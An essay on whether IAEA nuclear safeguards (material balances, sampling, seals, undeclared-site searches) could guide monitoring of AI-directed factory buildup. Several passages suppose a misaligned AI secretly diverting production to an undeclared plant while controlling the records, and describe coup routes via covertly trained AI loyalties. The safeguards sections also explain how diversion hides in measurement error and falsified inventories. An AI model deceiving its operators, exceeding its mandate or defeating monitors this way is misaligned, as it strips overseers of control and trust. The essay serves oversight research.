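# Arms-control verification tools as precedents for monitoring AI-directed physical buildup

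## What would someone watching AI-directed production need to detect?

Arms-control verification means checking whether states keep their promises about weapons. For more than sixty years, states have opened nuclear plants, missile bases and a few factories to foreign inspectors, exchanged data on what they own, and photographed one another from the air and from orbit. The best-known inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states divert civilian nuclear material to bombs. States developed these methods for plants that people managed and that expanded at a human pace.

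AI may change both conditions. Physical buildup is growth in factories, machines and weapons, as opposed to software or computing ability. In AI-directed production, AI systems replace human managers in deciding what to make, where and how. Either people or robots may do the physical work.

Rival states have the clearest reason to watch. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that if an automated economy doubles its output every year, a country with a two-year head start has four times its rival's production of every kind of weapon. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) suggests that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each opposing nuclear missile. Missiles that cannot get through do not deter an attack, so their owner would want to detect those factories well before they had built that many interceptors.

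The other reason is misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. If such a system wanted to take power by force, it could seize existing weapons or build new ones. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, is mostly about people who use AI to overthrow a government, but the four routes it lists also apply to misaligned AI. Three involve gaining control of autonomous weapons that an army has already deployed, through a command structure that obeys one person, loyalties that a developer has secretly trained in, or hacking. The fourth is to build new forces quickly and in secret. Today that is hardly possible, because raising a private army takes many people a long time and somebody notices. Forethought thinks AI could remove both obstacles, by compressing a decade of weapons research into months and by replacing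 the human workers who might reveal the project.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden AI takeover to the Chilean coup of 1973, which officers prepared in secret, and notes that an AI version might show as few signs. Counting factories would not detect such a takeover. Factory monitoring will also miss more as armies automate, because the more robots a military deploys, the less anyone seizing power has to build. But a buildup still takes floor space, electricity, parts and months of work, which monitors can look for.

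### How fast could a buildup go?

The usual starting point is Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the group labels a rough research note. It sets out three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human labour. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI systems plan the whole plant and tell workers in real time how to do their jobs better. Forethought guesses that more productive workers would multiply physical output by about 2, better-run firms by 3, and office workers who move to manual jobs once AI does their cognitive work by 2. Together these make a twelvefold gain, which Forethought rounds to tenfold.

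This stage would be hard to spot from outside. The first two factors, a sixfold gain, could happen in existing buildings with existing staff, so satellite photographs of a plant taken a year apart might show no new construction. But deliveries of material and shipments of finished goods would have to rise, and electricity use probably would too.

In the second stage, robots replace human labour, and robot-staffed factories make more robots and factories. Forethought estimates the first doubling time in two ways. The first is based on American manufacturing, which produces about $2.60 of value a year for every $5.40 of physical capital it uses. If all that value went into new capital, the stock would double in roughly two years, and better direction by AI might cut this by a factor of two to four. The second is based on how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. A robot that works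 day and night as well as a very good labourer does about $240,000 of work a year and costs perhaps $100,000, which gives five months. Building new factories quickly is expensive, which raises the estimate to between one and two years, but savings on human planning and engineering bring it back to about one year.

The estimate of "about a year" is not very firm. The main text settles on the order of a year, but the appendix that does the calculation ends on "a few years". Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reached a similar answer by a better method. He took the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and calculated how fast such an economy could copy itself if machines did all the labour. He found that output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays.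 The calculation assumes AI that can do the cognitive work humans do, but no other new technology. Growth would be slower at first than in the steady state. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double from today's base, then two more to double again.

The third stage is nanotechnology, very small machines that build other things and copies of themselves. Forethought points out that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so the fastest doubling time for machines might also be days or weeks. This is by far the most speculative part of the note, and nothing that follows depends on it.

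The acceleration within the second stage matters more to a watcher. As makers gain experience, robots get cheaper and the growth rate rises. Based on other industries, Forethought expects the stock of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. If it doubles three times, starting at one doubling a year, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months and the next three take nine months. The stock would then grow 512-fold in five and a quarter years, but only eightfold in the first three.

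### Robots and factories in 2026

The actual starting point is much lower. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimated how many robots the world made in 2025 and how fast annual output was growing.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output (2022–2025 trend) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
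| Quadrupeds (four-legged) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly robot vacuums | about 33 million | about 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |

The trend in humanoid robots is probably unreliable, even though it looks alarming, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers wanted the machines for research or marketing.

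New output needs new or refitted factories. Building a plant in China usually takes 10 to 12 months, or 6 to 9 if money is no object. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, but an American car plant can switch to a new product in 6 to 10 months. Because a refit happens indoors, it would be harder to detect from outside than new construction.

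Denain and Rivière base their estimate of floor space on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory where the American firm Agility aims to make 10,000 humanoid robots a year. They assume it will reach 60% of that target, or about 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year, which is close to the figure for car plants. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet (ten square kilometres) of factory, or some twenty plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. These would need 40,000 people to build them and between 40,000 and 120,000 to run them, which would be too large an operation to hide.

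By the same figure, however, a smaller buildup would need little floor space. Ten thousand humanoids a year need about 110,000 square feet, a warehouse the size of one and a half football pitches. Drones need even less. Production of the small drones that pilots steer through an onboard camera passed two million a year after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and it began in workshops with no factory line. Floor area is therefore a good sign of a buildup on the scale of a national economy, but a poor sign of a smaller one that could still do a lot of damage. Counting robots or their scarcer parts may work better for detecting smaller buildups.

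All the Epoch figures are for plants run by ordinary human engineers, managers and workers, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots, so they describe the slow case. Inspections timed by these figures would come too late if AI directed the work, though how much too late is hard to guess. Better planning would presumably save more time in fitting out a production line than in pouring concrete.

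AI already directs some production planning, but a person makes the final decision. The German engineering company Siemens and the American chipmaker NVIDIA have said they want to build the first fully AI-driven manufacturing sites, beginning with a Siemens electronics plant in Erlangen, Germany, that employs about 1,000 people. According to an October 2026 account by Siemens, an AI agent there drafts several production plans whenever new orders arrive, software tests them on a digital copy of the factory, and human planners see what each option would do. Леви (2026) describes this division of work in the headline of a report for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Окончательное решение остается за человеком* ("The final decision stays with a human").

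Whether a person approves an AI's production decisions depends partly on software settings. NVIDIA (2026) offers other manufacturers a blueprint for a "factory manager agent" that coordinates inspection, sends robots to fetch faulty parts and looks for the cause of defects. The developers who install it choose which decisions need an operator's review. An inspector on the shop floor could not tell by looking whether a planner had approved the day's schedule or someone had turned off the approval requirement.

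Someone watching for AI-directed production needs to detect whether an AI system is managing the work, which is a separate question from whether the factory has workers. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a car plant in Chongqing where more than 2,000 robots and autonomous vehicles finish a car every 60 seconds. Such "dark factories" can in theory run with the lights off. If a human manager schedules the robots' work, production is not AI-directed, whereas a crowded workshop that takes its orders from an AI system is. An observer relying on photographs of car parks and lit windows would mistake the dark factory for the AI-directed one.

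### How verification works

Suppose a company promises its government to keep no more than 10,000 robots. It files a declaration stating that it has 9,000 robots in three factories. Inspectors visit the factories and count the robots. If they find 9,000, the declaration is correct.

An accurate declaration may still be incomplete. Suppose the company has a fourth factory that it never mentioned. Inspectors could find every count at the other three correct, and the company would still have broken its promise. Inspectors therefore ask separately about correctness, whether what the company declared is true, and completeness, whether it declared everything it should have. They can check correctness in a day by walking through the listed sites. Checking completeness is far harder because they have to search places that are on no list. This difference has shaped much of the history of nuclear inspection.

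The check has to be independent of the company. Inspectors who count robots using the company's own database are only comparing its claims with its own records. They learn more by counting the robots themselves or by getting the electricity bills from the utility.

A monitoring system also needs a detection time, which is the longest delay allowed between a violation and its discovery. Suppose the fourth factory is another RoboFab and makes 6,000 robots a year, or 500 a month. If the government thinks 3,000 undeclared robots are dangerous, it has six months from the day the factory starts to detect them, less whatever time it needs to act. It has less time if production grows. A hidden stock that doubles every year can at most double between yearly inspections, but one that doubles every six weeks, like the rats, would grow about 400-fold.

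Finally, inspectors can raise false alarms, suspecting a violation where there is none. Suppose 1,000 warehouses could hold a robot factory and one does. A test, perhaps based on power use, flags a real factory 90% of the time and an ordinary warehouse 5% of the time. It will flag about 50 ordinary warehouses and probably the factory, so any given alarm has less than a 2% chance of being real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to one in a thousand raises that chance to nearly half. In practice, a stricter test also tends to miss more real cases, so governments have to choose which mistake they prefer. These terms come from nuclear inspection, and the IAEA (2022) maintains a glossary of those with a special meaning in its work.

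### Who hides the buildup, and from whom?

In the example, a company deceived its government. Most of arms control developed around a different case, in which a state hides a buildup from other states. Such a state controls the land, the roads and the police, and it can refuse entry. Outsiders have their own satellites and other remote sensors, which diplomats call national technical means, plus whatever access a treaty gives them. AI could help both sides. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) suggests that language models may replace some of the skilled people a government needs to design a bomb and conceal the work, while AI analysis of satellite images and trade data helps those who search. In its simulations, neither side clearly gains the advantage, and uncertainty about detection grows as AI improves.

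A government has far more power to look for a hidden buildup by one of its own companies, since it can audit, license and search. But looking would not have helped in one scenario from Forethought's coup report. A company automates its own staff, raises trillions of dollars, and builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government moves to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones. Until then, the company need not have hidden anything, because factories and robots are dual use, fit for both civilian and military purposes. Even a correct and complete declaration could have given no protection. In this case inspectors would have to watch how quickly a civilian plant could switch to military production, as well as what it makes.

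In the third case, an AI system hides the buildup from everyone, including the company that runs it. For example, a misaligned AI that schedules production at forty plants might send a little of the output to a forty-first. The managers would sign a declaration they believe, and their government would pass it to other governments in good faith. These people would have no reason to act as if they were hiding something, and the AI may keep the records that would expose it. But the company and the government both want the truth. If something makes them suspicious, they can open any door and count anything, which no hostile state would allow.

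Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, asked how investigators could detect loss of control over AI from public evidence, and interviewed 14 specialists. They distinguish an agent that escapes and gathers resources from one that an institution has legitimately deployed and that exceeds its intended limits. An AI that over-orders machine tools for its own factory is the second kind, which they judge possible with abilities AI systems already have. The traces they list include procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings, which they rate as easy to collect and of medium value. However, they say open sources cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Outsiders also have less evidence when an AI system runs entirely on its owner's premises, an option NVIDIA offers with its factory agent.

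Bollinger and colleagues report that as AI agents prove useful, the people in charge review their output less critically and lose track of what the agents have done. This can happen even if the AI isn't scheming. In AI-directed production, an additional plant would first show up as a purchase order, so someone would have to be reading the purchase orders to catch it then.

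## How does the IAEA check that no nuclear material is missing?

The IAEA made its first field inspection in 1962. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, every member state except the five recognised nuclear powers accepts checks, called safeguards, on all its peaceful nuclear material. Safeguards covered 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The basic method is an audit. A plant keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium, much as a bank keeps accounts of money, and inspectors check that the accounts agree with one another and with the material in the plant. However, a chemical plant can't measure dissolved plutonium as exactly as a bank can count money.

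### How much, and how soon?

The IAEA judges how large a loss matters using the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which somebody might be able to make one nuclear bomb. It is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is 25 kg of that isotope. For the low-enriched uranium that most power reactors use, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, because a bomb-maker would have to enrich the material further. All these figures allow for losses in manufacture.

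Some critics think these figures are far too high. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, recalls that his group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, proposed cutting the plutonium and highly enriched uranium figures by a factor of about eight. The group estimates that a state with little technical skill could get a 20-kiloton explosion from 6 kg of plutonium, and that a highly skilled one could get a single kiloton from 1 kg. The proposed cut therefore fits a skilled state that would settle for a small bomb, while a less skilled state would need an amount much closer to the official figure.

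The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn stolen material into finished bomb parts if everything else were ready. The estimate is 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds such as plutonium oxide, one to three months for used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

The IAEA uses these estimates to set its timeliness goals, which are target times for detecting a sudden theft of one significant quantity. The 2001 edition of its glossary lists them as one month for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in used fuel, and one year for low-enriched and natural uranium. The agency may set longer goals for a state where it has concluded that there is no hidden nuclear activity.

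Cochran finds the one-month goal puzzling because, by the IAEA's estimate, a state could finish its bomb parts in a week and a half. He estimates that in 1945 Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He also thinks a month is too short for diplomacy, because the IAEA's staff must first report to its governing board, and the board to the UN Security Council. Even an alarm that met the goal might therefore come too late to stop the first bomb. The goal's remaining value is deterrence, since a government that expects discovery within weeks may decide not to try.

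An advisory group of technical experts proposed these numbers in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections. The group also recommended a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a diversion and a false alarm rate of no more than 5%, but none of these figures became requirements.

### Keeping the books

The operator of a nuclear plant divides the plant into material balance areas. An area can be a store, a workshop or a whole building, as long as staff can measure everything that crosses its boundary and everything inside it. They record the weight and composition of every batch that enters or leaves, down to the gram for plutonium. They then add the arrivals to the last measured stock and subtract the departures to get the book inventory, which is the amount that should be there.

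The state must then send the IAEA details of each month's changes within 30 days of the end of that month. Usually once a year, the operator also takes a physical inventory, which means stopping work, cleaning out the equipment and measuring everything in the area. The state has 30 days to send in those results too.

Inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's reports and with supporting papers such as delivery notes and laboratory results. The IAEA also matches the shipments one area reports with the receipts another area reports, including shipments between countries. It asks states about unmatched foreign transfers above roughly 0.002 of a significant quantity, which for plutonium is 16 grams. To hide a delivery, a plant would therefore need a supplier willing to omit it from its own records.

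Once the operator has measured the stock, one line of arithmetic closes the balance:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

"Material unaccounted for" (MUF) is the difference between how much nuclear material a facility should have according to its books and how much its staff measure. Suppose a workshop that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships out 395 kg. According to its books, it should have 105 kg. If the staff measure 103.5 kg, the MUF is 1.5 kg. That difference alone doesn't show whether any plutonium was stolen.

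### Why the balance never comes out at zero

A power reactor's fuel comes in sealed assemblies, each with its own number. Inspectors count the assemblies, read the numbers and check that nobody has opened them. The IAEA calls this material in item form. The expected material unaccounted for (MUF) is exactly zero, and any other result points to a mistake in the records or missing material. Robots with serial numbers would also be items, and a later section discusses how well counting them would work.

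Bulk material is loose powder, liquid or gas, or pellets too small and numerous to number individually. No measurement except counting is completely accurate, according to Shoman (2024) in *MAPIT User's Guide*, the manual for a Sandia National Laboratories program that tests plants' material accounts. He models a reading as the true value multiplied by (1 + r + s). The term r is random error, which changes with every reading, so averaging many readings reduces it. The term s is systematic error, such as the error from a scale that reads slightly heavy. It stays the same until somebody recalibrates the instrument, so repeating the measurement doesn't reduce it.

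Some material also stays in the plant without being weighed. Powder clings to the inside of equipment, and plutonium deposits on pipe walls. Engineers call this hold-up and mostly have to estimate it.

Statisticians combine all these uncertainties into one number, sigma-MUF, the standard deviation of the MUF a plant would report if no material had been diverted. If the errors follow a bell curve, that MUF will fall within one sigma of zero about two years in three, and within two sigma about 95% of the time. The IAEA publishes the error it expects for each kind of plant, as a share of the material handled: 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel, 1% for plutonium reprocessing (chemically separating plutonium from used fuel), 4% for scrap stores and 25% for waste stores.

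The fuel workshop handled 400 kg, so its sigma is about 2 kg. Even with no material missing, it would show a gap of 1.5 kg or more in either direction nearly half the time, so a 1.5 kg gap does not justify an alarm.

### What a large plant can hide

Inspectors set the alarm at 1.645 sigma, a level that an honest plant will exceed only 5% of the time. For a theft to set off the alarm 95% of the time, it has to raise the expected MUF another 1.645 sigma above that level. The smallest loss that inspectors can reliably catch is therefore 3.29 sigma. Catching the theft of 8 kg requires a sigma of at most about 2.4 kg (8 divided by 3.29), which the workshop meets with a sigma of 2 kg.

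An annual material balance at a large reprocessing plant cannot reliably reveal the theft of one bomb's worth of plutonium, about 8 kg. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with 1% measurement error, the standard deviation of its balance is 80 kg. The balance can then reliably reveal only losses above about 260 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs. If somebody stole 8 kg, the probability of an alarm would be about 6%, compared with 5% if nobody had stolen anything.

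Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this calculation in 1990 for Japan's Rokkasho plant, which was designed to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, and got 246 kg. Lyman (2005), a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, found in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* that the IAEA's expected error for reprocessing was still 1%. The agency's 2022 glossary gives the same figure. The agency set these values in the 1970s as what a plant should achieve in normal operation, so a good modern plant may do better, but it would have to do about 33 times better to catch 8 kg in an annual balance.

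The obvious remedy is to close the balance more often, so that less material passes through between one stocktaking and the next. For the same plant, ignoring errors in measuring the stock itself:

| Time between balances | Plutonium handled | Sigma | Loss reliably caught | Chance of catching a sudden 8 kg theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg | 6% |
| Three months | 2,000 kg | 20 kg | 66 kg | 11% |
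| One month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg | 33% |
| One week | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg | over 99% |

Miller pointed out that weekly material balances would be enough. But a full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so the plant would have no time to operate. The alternative is near-real-time accountancy, in which the operator keeps the plant running and uses instruments and models to estimate what is inside each vessel. How much this helps depends on how accurate the estimates are.

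A thief can also evade weekly balances by taking 154 grams a week for a year, since each week's loss is only a tenth of that week's sigma. Inspectors can add the weekly results together. If the errors are random, they partly cancel and the yearly sigma is about 11 kg, so inspectors can reliably detect a loss of 37 kg. If every reading came from the same miscalibrated instrument, the errors don't cancel and the yearly sigma is back at 80 kg.

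Frequent testing also causes more false alarms. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, a plant that balances its material accounts every week will have two or three false alarms a year even when nothing is missing. The IAEA's current glossary gives 1% as an example of an acceptable rate. That would cut false alarms to about one every two years, but it would also raise the smallest loss that the annual balance reliably detects from 263 kg to about 320 kg.

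Large plants are harder to check because inspectors' error grows with the amount of material handled, while a bomb still takes 8 kg of plutonium. The same would be true of steel or battery chemicals in AI-directed production. If inspectors' error stayed at 1% of output, the amount that could go missing unnoticed would double whenever output doubled. Under the nuclear rules, inspection effort would not keep up with output either. For plants that handle plutonium, the IAEA's standard agreement caps routine inspection at 30 person-days a year multiplied by the square root of the kilograms of plutonium held or processed. An 8,000 kg plant gets at most about 2,700 person-days, or nine inspectors working full time, and a plant four times the size gets at most twice as many.

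### Checking the operator's measurements

An operator who wants to steal 8 kg can record exactly what remains and hope that the gap passes for measurement error. The IAEA calls this diversion into MUF. The operator can instead falsify the closing stock so that the MUF comes out at zero. Some container in the store then holds less than the amount on its label, and inspectors will find the shortfall only if they measure that container. The IAEA calls this diversion into D, where D is the difference between the operator's measurements and the inspectors'.

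Inspectors cannot measure every container, so they choose some at random. The IAEA works out how many with this formula:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

N is the number of containers, d is the number a thief would have to tamper with, and β is the accepted chance that inspectors miss all of the tampered ones. Suppose a store holds 500 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A thief could get 8 kg by emptying four. Inspectors must check 219 cans for a 90% chance of picking at least one empty can, 80 for a 50% chance, and 28 for a 20% chance. The IAEA uses all three probabilities, depending on the case.

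The thief could instead skim a tenth of the plutonium from each of 40 cans. Inspectors would then need to check only 28 cans for a 90% chance of picking one that had been skimmed, but they would need an instrument that detects a 10% shortfall. If the thief takes 1% from each of 400 cans, checking three is enough, provided the inspectors can measure them to much better than 1%. That normally means weighing the can and sending a sample to a laboratory. So inspectors combine methods, checking many cans with a quick radiation detector that shows whether the plutonium is there at all, and measuring a few precisely.

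The inspectors then extrapolate the differences they found to the whole store and recalculate the MUF from their own measurements. If 8 kg is missing, their figure should be 8 kg, give or take measurement error, whether or not the operator lied. Because of that error, a falsified record is easy to catch in a store full of cans but hard to catch in a plant where everyone's measurements are uncertain by tens of kilograms.

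An operator might also hide missing material by borrowing some from a neighbouring plant for the day of the inspection, so that inspectors count it twice. To prevent this, inspectors can visit both plants at once. At some fuel factories, the operator instead sends a daily account of its work to a secure electronic mailbox, and inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates. The operator cannot adjust its account to suit the visit because it has already sent it. For ordinary visits, a plant that handles plutonium gets at least 24 hours' notice.

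Inspectors also need to check waste. If nobody verifies how much plutonium an operator discards, the operator can declare whatever amount makes the accounts balance. The IAEA calls such entries "MUF tuners", where MUF stands for "material unaccounted for".

### Seals and cameras

Inspectors are away most of the time, so they use seals, cameras and radiation detectors to monitor material between visits. After measuring a container, they can close it with a seal, a tag that nobody can remove without leaving signs. Some seals are loops of wire with a unique pattern on the seal's body, while others send light round a fibre-optic loop and record the time of every opening. If the seal is intact at the next visit, inspectors don't have to measure the contents again. Cameras monitor doors, cranes and cooling ponds, and unattended radiation detectors count used fuel as it leaves a reactor. Where the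 state agrees, the instruments can send their data straight to the agency.

The IAEA calls these measures containment and surveillance, and uses them to supplement accountancy. A broken seal does not prove theft, since somebody may have broken it by accident or in an emergency. Inspectors settle the question by measuring the material again, which is easy for a can in a store and much harder for plutonium halfway through a chemical process.

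Seals and cameras can cover only part of a reprocessing plant, according to Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* Some plants have seals on the tanks that hold plutonium solution and cameras over the pond where used fuel arrives, but much of the plant is a tangle of pipes, valves, pumps and tanks that neither can cover. They conclude that seals and cameras are useful but do not replace better accounting.

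### Missing plutonium at Tokai

Operators have reported large gaps, and the best-documented cases come from Tokai, a nuclear centre on Japan's Pacific coast. A factory there began making plutonium fuel in 1988, and powder soon built up inside its gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium. The operator, a state corporation called PNC, worked with American experts on a system to measure the powder in place, but the readings were uncertain by about 15%. By 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kg of plutonium, more than eight significant quantities. Even if the readings had accounted for all of it, they were too uncertain for the IAEA to rule out, at 95% confidence, that somebody had taken enough for a bomb.

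The agency asked PNC to cut the gloveboxes open and measure what was inside, but PNC refused. According to Lyman, the dispute stayed unresolved until the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington pressure group, made it public in 1994. PNC then shut the factory, recovered the powder and installed new equipment, at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg. Most of the missing plutonium had been in the factory all along, though the remaining MUF could still be more than one significant quantity.

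Elsewhere at Tokai, decades of fuel research had left scrap containing 100 to 150 kg of plutonium, according to press reports. Much of it was damp or impure, and the best available instrument had an uncertainty of 10 to 50% when measuring badly contaminated scrap. Even at 10%, measurements of a 150 kg stock would have a sigma of 15 kg, so inspectors could reliably detect only a loss of about 50 kg or more. In 1998 the IAEA announced a five-year programme in which the operator would process the scrap into a uniform material that laboratories could measure. Lyman could find no public account of how the programme ended.

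The largest gap was at Tokai's reprocessing plant, which opened in 1977. In January 2003 Japan announced that the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the used fuel sent there should have contained, according to estimates made before the fuel arrived. That was about 25 significant quantities, and nearly 3% of all the plutonium the plant had processed. Some months later the government explained most of the gap. It attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal casings of the used fuel, and 29 kg to radioactive decay into another element, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman reasonably doubts that anybody could know these figures so precisely, since plutonium in waste and casings is the hardest to measure. None of this shows that anyone stole plutonium, but the accounts could not rule out theft.

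### A real loss at Sellafield

In 2005, an accident at the Thorp reprocessing plant at Sellafield, in Britain, tested nuclear material accountancy on a real loss. A pipe had been leaking next to the tank where staff made the first measurement of incoming fuel. About 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel, containing about 190 kg of plutonium, ran out onto the floor of a closed cell.

Several of the plant's safety instruments were broken, and the people who kept the plutonium accounts were the first to notice a problem. They noticed it only after eight months, and the operator took another month to confirm a leak. The rules that applied at Thorp, like the IAEA's, called for detecting the loss of 8 kg within one month. In 2001 the operator and the European inspectorate that checked the plant had jointly described its near-real-time accountancy as fully operational. After the leak, the operator explained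 that the system was never meant to track material that closely. Nobody at Thorp was trying to hide the loss, either, whereas a thief would have tried to make the figures agree.

### Does the whole system do better than its arithmetic?

Accountancy alone cannot reliably catch the theft of one bomb's worth of plutonium from a large reprocessing plant. The IAEA acknowledged this for years and worked to a relaxed target, the "accountancy verification goal", based on what measurements could detect. It dropped the term from its 1991 criteria, a change that Lyman suspects also hid an embarrassing number.

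A few kilograms might disappear into the measurement error, but the IAEA argues that a thief would still have to get them past cameras, seals and radiation detectors. In newer systems, software also compares each operation that the operator declares with what the agency's own instruments recorded. At some plants, an irreversible step, such as welding shut a container of used fuel, can wait until the two match. These measures must raise the chance of catching a thief, but it is hard to say by how much, because the formulas statisticians use to calculate the odds that a material balance will reveal a loss of 8 kg have no equivalent for a camera that a thief knows how to avoid.

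The IAEA's scores for meeting its inspection goals measure how much of the planned work inspectors finished, so they cannot establish that no material is missing. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, reports that in 2000 the agency fully met its quantity goal at 88% of the 276 facilities that held plutonium, highly enriched uranium or used fuel, and its timeliness goals at 85% (FDD, 2017). The agency counted a goal as met when inspectors had carried out the prescribed checks and resolved any large anomalies in good time. A plant could therefore fully meet the goals even if its measurement uncertainty (sigma) was 80 kg.

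Several countries worked for a decade or more on the safeguards system at Rokkasho, which was meant to be the best possible. Its designers said that open and full cooperation between the IAEA, the state and the operator mattered most to their success. Lyman concludes from this that even an excellent system would probably fail if the operator did not cooperate. He also objects that the inspectors share a laboratory with the operator, which gives the operator a chance to tamper. A company that suspected its own production AI would have less reason to obstruct inspectors, but PNC presumably had nothing to hide either, and it resisted opening its gloveboxes until the dispute became public.

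Inspectors' access is a problem even in friendly countries. When inspectors arrived at Brazil's Resende enrichment plant in 2004, they found large parts of it behind walls and covers, which Brazil said protected commercial secrets. Brazil and the IAEA reached an agreement later that year.

Another argument for accepting weak accounts is that stolen material usually needs more processing before it can be used in a bomb. If the IAEA is confident that a state has no secret plant to process it in, a few missing kilograms matter less. The agency therefore reduces its checks at some declared plants in states where it has found no sign of hidden activity. Kuperman and colleagues object that this requires the IAEA to find every secret plant, and assumes that nobody ships the material to another country. Iraq is an example of the risk. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards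 and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), it emerged after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, partly close to the research sites that IAEA inspectors were visiting.

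## How does the IAEA look for sites that nobody declared?

Inspectors could truthfully report that no declared material was missing from a country whose government was making bomb material at a secret plant. The state could mine uranium at an undeclared site and enrich it in an undeclared building, so that none of it passed through a declared plant. By the figures in *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, a 2005 study from the US National Academies, 1,000 kg of natural uranium yields about 4 kg of bomb-grade uranium, so one significant quantity takes about seven tonnes of natural uranium.

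Until the 1990s, IAEA inspectors generally visited only declared plants, even though the agency's agreements covered all of a state's nuclear material, declared or not. The agency could ask for a "special inspection" somewhere else, but it almost never did.

### How the secret programmes came to light

Inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year in the 1980s and found nothing wrong with the accounts. Meanwhile, Iraq was enriching uranium elsewhere with calutrons, which separate isotopes with huge electromagnets. The United States had used calutrons for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned them as wasteful, so foreign intelligence agencies were not looking for them. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft bombed the main calutron plant without knowing what it was. After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq,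 and an Iraqi defector described the calutrons to American officials. That June, inspectors near Fallujah photographed trucks driving away with calutron parts while Iraqi guards fired over the inspectors' heads. Iraq admitted the programme in July.

In North Korea, inspectors found the first evidence themselves. In May 1992 the government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all on one occasion in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant with cloths and sent the dust to laboratories. Freshly separated plutonium contains almost no americium, but about 5% of the isotope plutonium-241 turns into americium each year, so chemists can use the ratio of the two to date the separation. The samples indicated separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. American satellite photographs then revealed a disguised waste store, and samples from it might have shown how much plutonium the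 country had made. The IAEA demanded a special inspection in February 1993. North Korea refused, announced a month later that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested its first bomb in 2006.

Syria secretly built a reactor with North Korean help in the desert at Deir ez-Zor. The builders enclosed it in a plain building and ran the cooling pipes underground, so from above it looked like a large shed. Israeli aircraft bombed it on 6 September 2007. The IAEA received the evidence only in April 2008, when the United States released photographs from inside the building. By the time inspectors arrived that June, Syria had cleared the wreckage and put up a new building there. They still found particles of processed uranium, and in 2011 the IAEA's board ruled that Syria had broken its safeguards agreement.

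An Iranian exile group publicly revealed the Natanz enrichment plant in August 2002, though American intelligence probably knew about it already. Iran could argue that it hadn't yet broken a rule by not declaring the plant, because its agreement then required design details only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 2003 Iran accepted a stricter clause, modified Code 3.1, under which a state must report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one.

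Inspectors also asked to take samples at Kalaye Electric, a Tehran workshop that passed as a watch factory. Iran delayed them for months and refurbished the building. The samples they took in August 2003 still contained enriched uranium, and Iran then admitted testing centrifuges there.

Iran's next secret plant was Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. By then Iran had stopped applying modified Code 3.1. It told the IAEA about Fordow on 21 September 2009, presumably because it had learned that other countries knew about the site. Four days later, the American, British and French leaders announced that their intelligence agencies had been watching it for years.

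### What the Additional Protocol added

Governments responded to undeclared nuclear work in Iraq and North Korea with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the IAEA's board approved in 1997. Adopting it is voluntary, and about 140 states now have a protocol in force.

The older agreements require a state to report its nuclear material and the plants that handle it. The Protocol also requires it to report its uranium mines, its nuclear fuel cycle research (even if that research uses no nuclear material), every building on a nuclear site, and its exports of specialised equipment. The state must also list the workshops that make centrifuge rotors or assemble centrifuges, and say how much they produce.

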